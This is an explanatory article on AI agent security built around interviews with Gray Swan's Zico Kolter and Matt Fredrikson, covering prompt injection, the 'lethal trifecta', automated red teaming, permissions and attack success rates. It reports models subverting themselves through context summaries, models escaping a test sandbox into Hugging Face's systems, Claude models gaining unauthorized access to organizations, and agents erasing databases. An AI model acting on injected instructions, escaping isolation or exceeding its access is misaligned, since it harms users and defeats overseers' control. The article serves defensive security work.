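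Kolter doesn't expect anyone to eliminate these drawbacks. He wants a better combination of security and usability than companies have now, and he thinks small filter models can provide it with little extra computation. Although he helped prove a guarantee for image classifiers, he said that a proof that nobody can trick an agent is a good goal that researchers probably won't reach soon. He compared this to ordinary software, which always has bugs but which people still use productively. OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion about its own browser agent. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that the company thinks prompt injection may never be fully solved.

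Fredrikson thought the comparison with software was good but failed in one important respect. A programmer who finds a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, can fix it in well-known ways, such as adding a length check or rewriting the code in a language that prevents the error. Nobody has an equivalent repair for a model that follows a stranger's instructions, since training it on known attacks leaves it vulnerable to others. This weakens Kolter's analogy considerably, because software security depends on being able to fix a bug once someone reports it.

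### Automated red teaming

Without a known fix, a company has to keep looking for new attacks. Gray Swan first relied on people, who compete for prizes in its public arena. It has since trained Shade to do the same work automatically. Kolter said the leading general models are very bad at this, partly because their safety training makes them refuse to attack another model. He also said red teaming requires producing inputs unlike anything the target normally sees, which is a different skill from most of what models learn. So Shade needed special training on large amounts of data from skilled people.

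Kolter told Latent Space that Shade had become "quite a bit better" than people at breaking models, and mentioned a recent competition between the two. Fredrikson immediately qualified this, saying that Shade finds more successful attacks in a fixed amount of time on a specific set of tasks, but that he didn't think it had reached superhuman red teaming in general. A time limit favors a program because it can try far more variations in an afternoon than a person can. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Shade would find an unusual attack that takes an expert a month to discover.

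Even so, speed helps a company that wants to test every new version of an agent. Anthropic has used Shade to test its models in coding environments. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, includes results from Shade and from later rounds of the prompt-injection competition. Attackers could presumably train a similar system, and a company that used only human testers would then fall behind them.

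### Interpretability and the next few years

Kolter's longer-term hope is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. He compared it to neuroscience with much better equipment. A researcher can observe every artificial neuron in a model, return the model to an earlier state and see what happens when one thing is changed. None of this is possible with a human brain, but he said we still don't understand either models or brains very well.

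Kolter thought interpretability was far behind the models' abilities and not yet really a science, because researchers mostly test small hypotheses in isolation. He had become more optimistic because coding agents can now run these experiments in large numbers. He thought the tools were already good enough, but researchers lacked the time and patience to use them on that scale. Fredrikson made a similar argument about formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys a given rule. Such code can take people 10 or 20 times as long to write, but an agent could do the tedious part. That would secure the programs around a model, though not the model itself.

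If the work succeeds, researchers could identify the patterns of activity that lead to a behavior and suppress or encourage them with more certainty. Circuit breakers already change a model's internal states, but researchers choose those states using examples, without knowing what each one does. Understanding these states better might show why some attacks still get through. This is still a hope. More experiments won't help much unless researchers can also tell which explanations are right.

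Kolter expects companies to keep using AI productively despite its weaknesses, and models to keep getting more robust as long as developers train them for it. Fredrikson said companies can already deploy agents effectively with the best security available, but that what this will mean in one or two years is still a research question. But both men also expect a major public breach through prompt injection, which Kolter said would not shock anyone. The company's name refers to this sort of event, one that is unlikely but foreseeable.

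## 2025 and 2026: security when language models act as agents

Gray Swan's red teaming for AI developers used to consist mostly of getting chatbots to break content rules. Fredrikson told Latent Space that it now focuses on agents and their tools, because a successful attack on an agent can do much more damage. A tricked agent acts with whatever access its owner has given it, while a tricked chatbot only produces text, which the user can ignore. Security Boulevard (2026) contrasts a chatbot that embarrasses a company by writing a rude poem with a browser agent that causes a security breach by forwarding internal emails.

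Agents can also cause harm when nobody is attacking them. Fredrikson said companies sometimes come to Gray Swan after an agent has erased a live database.

### Four categories of risk

Kolter divides the risks of AI into four categories, according to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of its podcast with him:

- security threats, such as prompt injection and stolen data
- effects on society, including jobs, the economy and mental health
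- catastrophic harm by people who use AI's abilities maliciously
- superintelligence that nobody can control

In February 2025, in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, he had listed only three, leaving out the effects on society. By that autumn he was discussing deepfakes and vulnerable people's relationships with chatbots in Carnegie Mellon University's *Guiding a Safe Future for AI* (2025). He also told the Associated Press, in the interview that Fortune published, that OpenAI's safety committee was concerned with more than existential risks.

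Of the three risks on his earlier list, he expected outsiders manipulating someone's AI to become serious first, followed by users misusing their own AI, and then AI acting outside anyone's control. But he said researchers should work on all three at once, because the later ones could do far more harm.

Companies have a commercial reason to stop prompt injection, since customers won't keep using an agent that occasionally uploads their financial records. They have less reason to prevent misuse, because the victims may not be customers. Kolter thought developers were getting better at assessing misuse but still had to work out the right safeguards. Removing all knowledge of biology from a model, for example, would also prevent it from helping to develop vaccines. He was least certain about loss of control. He had once considered it speculative, and he said researchers still relied on "vibes"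 to judge how much their work reduced the risk.

### Indirect prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, belongs to the first category. In February 2025, Kolter said he wanted an AI to read and answer his email, but a stranger could email it instructions to send out university acceptance letters. He called this vulnerability the single obstacle to widespread use of agents. That claim was too strong, because by June 2026 he was describing Codex and Claude Code as agents that everyone uses, although nobody had solved the problem.

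On Latent Space, Kolter explained the risk using the "lethal trifecta", a term from the programmer Simon Willison. An agent can leak data when it reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and has a way to send data out.

Suppose Dana is planning a surprise party and has the guest list in her mailbox. She asks an email assistant to summarize her new messages. One is an advertisement from a stranger, with a hidden instruction to send the guest list to the stranger's address. If the assistant follows it, it finds the list and emails it out. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this:

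| Change to the assistant | Why the list stays private | What Dana loses |
|---|---|---|
| It reads only messages that Dana wrote herself | The hidden instruction never reaches it | Summaries of incoming mail |
| It sees only the new messages, not the rest of the mailbox | It has no guest list to send | Answers that draw on older mail |
| It can write summaries for Dana but can't contact anyone else | It has no way to send the list | Automatic replies |

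The last change has to cover more than email, because an assistant that can open web pages can also send data through a web request. People rarely make these changes because each one removes something that made the assistant useful.

Injected instructions can also cause harm other than the leaks the trifecta describes. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition, whose test scenarios include destroying data and making unintended payments. An agent can do either without leaking private information, so a company also has to limit what its agents can delete or buy.

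Kolter added that an agent working only with trusted material is safe from prompt injection, since "you can't prompt-inject yourself". A later report, highlighted by Willison (2026), describes an exception. When an agent runs out of room for its working text, it writes a summary and continues from that. OpenAI found some models in training using these summaries to subvert themselves. No third party was involved, so excluding untrusted text would not have helped.

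### Many users, few models

Kolter worries particularly about correlated failures because so many people rely on the same few models. Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent, and a new attack has a 1% chance of working on any given agent. The expected number of breaches is 10 whether or not the agents fail together. If they fail independently, about 10 companies suffer a breach, and a breach at all 1,000 is practically impossible. If they all run the same model and the attack works on all of them or none, there is a 99% chance of no breaches and a 1% chance of 1,000.

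Real deployments fall between these extremes, since companies give the same model different tools and instructions. Using a different model from everyone else helps only partly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long contest in which participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against agents built on 22 models. Only about 3% succeeded, but the successful attacks often worked on other models too. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, put the share that transfers at 15 to 50%, so an attack that works on one company's agent is probably a danger to others.

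One advantage of concentration is that a developer who makes a widely used model more robust protects all its users at once. But attackers also have more reason to study such a model.

### People and browser agents

A person doing an agent's job can also fall for tricks, but companies often compare the agent's safety with perfection. Gray Swan tested both people and agents in its Human Browser Agent Robustness Challenge, which Fredrikson described on Latent Space. Either a gig worker or one of several AI agents carried out tasks in a web browser. The attackers knew which they faced, so they could use their best phishing on the people and their best prompt injection on the agents.

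People came fourth in the ranking. Skilled attackers fooled them 60 to 70% of the time, though success varied a lot with the attacker's skill. Some agents were very easy to hijack, but only a handful of attacks worked on the best two or so. Fredrikson was surprised that any model was already that robust.

Kolter said leading models still fall for things that no person would, such as an email that says this is a simulation and asks the reader to forward all future messages to an unknown address. He did not conclude that agents are safer than people, as some claim self-driving cars are. He also described language models as an alien kind of intelligence, very different from people's. A small experiment by sohambuilds supports this description, since countdown timers and other signs of urgency, which are standard in phishing, had no detectable effect on four models.

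The human result also depends on who took part, since gig workers doing assigned tasks may be less careful than employees protecting their own accounts. A phishing message that fools one worker may not fool the next, but an attack on an agent may work on every copy of it. Replacing a whole workforce with copies of an agent could therefore make a very large breach more likely, even if the agent falls for fewer tricks than a person.

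### Permissions and OpenClaw

An agent that falls for the fake simulation can do little harm if it has no permission to forward email. Kolter therefore recommends ordinary security measures alongside a filter model such as Gray Swan's Cygnal. One measure is isolation, which means running the agent where it can't reach the rest of a company's network. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and access control limits what the requester can read or change. Fredrikson gave the example of a bank, where an agent needs some information to do its job but should not have access to every customer's account.

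Most agents currently inherit all their user's permissions, which Fredrikson called a disaster. Kolter expected this to change very soon because it has to. He predicted that people would first get separate profiles for different parts of their lives, such as one agent for their work accounts and another for their home accounts. Finer divisions would come later. He said agents are extremely bad at keeping these parts of life separate, though people are good at it.

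In Dana's case, a work profile would protect the guest list from an instruction hidden in a work email. It would not protect her other work messages, so separate profiles limit the damage but don't prevent the attack. Fredrikson also predicted that an agent with limited permissions will get stuck and ask for more, and that people who see such requests all day will start approving them automatically.

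How well a company can protect an agent also depends on how much the agent can do. Kolter thought Cygnal worked quite well for coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, as long as the user hadn't added too many plug-ins. OpenClaw is an agent that people connect to all sorts of accounts and devices, including, in one case he mentioned, a Peloton exercise machine. He said protecting everything it can do was still future work. Gray Swan collected records of people using OpenClaw in many settings, ran its automated red-teaming system against them, and found a successful attack in every one.

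Kolter's admission about OpenClaw goes against his commercial interest, so it is easier to believe than his assessment of coding agents. Zhao and Cui (2026) also found in *ClawTrap* that people were starting to use OpenClaw for important work before researchers had adequately tested its security. Companies feel pressure to allow it anyway. Fredrikson said engineers tell their employers that they will fall behind without it.

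### How much autonomy?

This pressure was already a point of disagreement at the February 2025 fireside chat, where a questioner asked whether companies needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. The physicist Max Tegmark describes AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The questioner wondered whether companies could build systems with only two of the three, such as a tool that knows a great deal about everything but acts only when asked.

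In his answer, Kolter defended AI companies more than he argued for building tools instead of AGI. He used "AGI" to mean a system that is general and intelligent, and said that few labs were trying to make one fully autonomous. He said the labs wanted limits on what their agents could do.

Shlegeris doubted that the limits would last. His own agent made him press Enter before it ran each command, and he thought the obvious next step was to remove that requirement. He said that checking everything would be tedious, and compared a tightly restricted AI to an untrusted contractor with limited access. Kolter replied that removing the keypress would still not make the agent fully autonomous. Shlegeris's agent used Claude over the internet and was no less useful for lacking access to the model's weights. Kolter was mainly concerned about an agent that could access its own weights and code, and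 said that, as far as he knew, OpenAI had no such system.

OpenClaw shows that Shlegeris was right about the pressure for convenience. Kolter's distinction still matters because an agent that can copy or modify itself would be much harder to stop, but agents can do serious harm without access to their own weights.

Kolter also said he was more concerned about powerful systems that companies release than about those they use internally, and did not expect this to change in the very near future. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorized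 access to three organizations. These incidents happened during testing, so rules that apply only at release would have come too late to prevent them.

Shlegeris then asked whether companies could secure their models before AGI arrived. Some experts wanted a level of protection called SL-5, which could take five years to build, while his friends at AI companies expected superintelligence in three. Kolter thought adequate security within three years was possible but would take a lot of work. He said a lower level, SL-3, could be enough for AI that replaces some human labor.

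He also thought the discussion paid too much attention to stolen weights. A competitor can train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation, and then release the result openly. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this, because the company that owns the better model has to let customers use it. Kolter admitted that this makes the security problem worse than Shlegeris had suggested.

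Shlegeris asked what would happen if the danger grew but the evidence never became clear. Kolter didn't know, but he favored looking for ways to slow any sudden takeoff in AI's abilities, and he wanted researchers to stay ready to change their minds. This is sensible, but it does little to help a company decide when to stop a particular release.

### Insurance and standards

Insurance could give companies a financial reason to restrict their agents. Kolter told Latent Space that an insurer could use red teaming to measure a customer's risk, then require safeguards before offering a policy. Gray Swan already works with the AI Underwriting Company on such assessments. He said the industry lacked a compliance framework that regulators everywhere accept. The closest equivalent in ordinary software is SOC 2, a voluntary standard for how companies protect data. Kolter criticized it as shaped more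 by accountants than by security experts.

Under this arrangement, Gray Swan would benefit from both measuring the risk and selling the remedy. Kolter said the company shouldn't be the only provider, and the podcast's host pointed out that an insurer needs an independent assessor.

Correlated failures would also make insurance difficult. An insurer can normally pay for one customer's fire with the premiums of many customers who had none. If most of its customers use the same model, one successful attack could bring claims from all of them at once. The insurer would have to limit how many customers depend on each model, or charge enough to cover the worst case.

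### Injection rates and the predicted breach

Fredrikson and Kolter expect a major public breach, and Fredrikson thought it would create demand for such insurance. Anthropic's newest results might seem to make a breach less likely. The Decoder reports that attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

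This is a large improvement on August 2025, when the security expert Bruce Schneier said that no AI agent was secure against these attacks (quoted in Willison, 2025). But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers also look for weaknesses that the tests missed.

Dziemian and colleagues reported a 0.5% success rate for single attempts against Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 of them would succeed about 7% of the time, so the 2.0% rate for Opus 5 is better than it looks next to the 0.5%. This comparison is only rough because the tests differ.

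Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. But without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison. A model can therefore become more resistant to attacks by third parties, Kolter's first category of risk, without getting better at refusing malicious requests from its own user.

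Comparable figures from other developers have been harder to find. An early 2026 VentureBeat comparison of three developers found that only Anthropic had published how attack success rates changed between 1 and 200 attempts. In an outside test, jailbreak success rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns of conversation, but OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no equivalent test. Public competitions provide some of the missing evidence. By November 2026, Gray Swan had started a three-week challenge, with large prizes, to attack agents as companies deploy them.

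Kolter's prediction is hard to test because he gave no date and didn't say how large a breach would have to be. When he made it in June 2026, the host knew only of small cases involving Hertz and airlines. Fredrikson said companies don't always publicize attacks and he knew of some that had done real damage. The breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July were serious and public, but they happened during cybersecurity tests and weren't caused by prompt injection, so they don't confirm the prediction.

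Lower success rates may not delay such a breach for long if companies keep deploying more agents. The drop from 5.5% to 2.0% cuts successful attacks by almost two thirds, but tripling the number of agents attackers can target would offset this.
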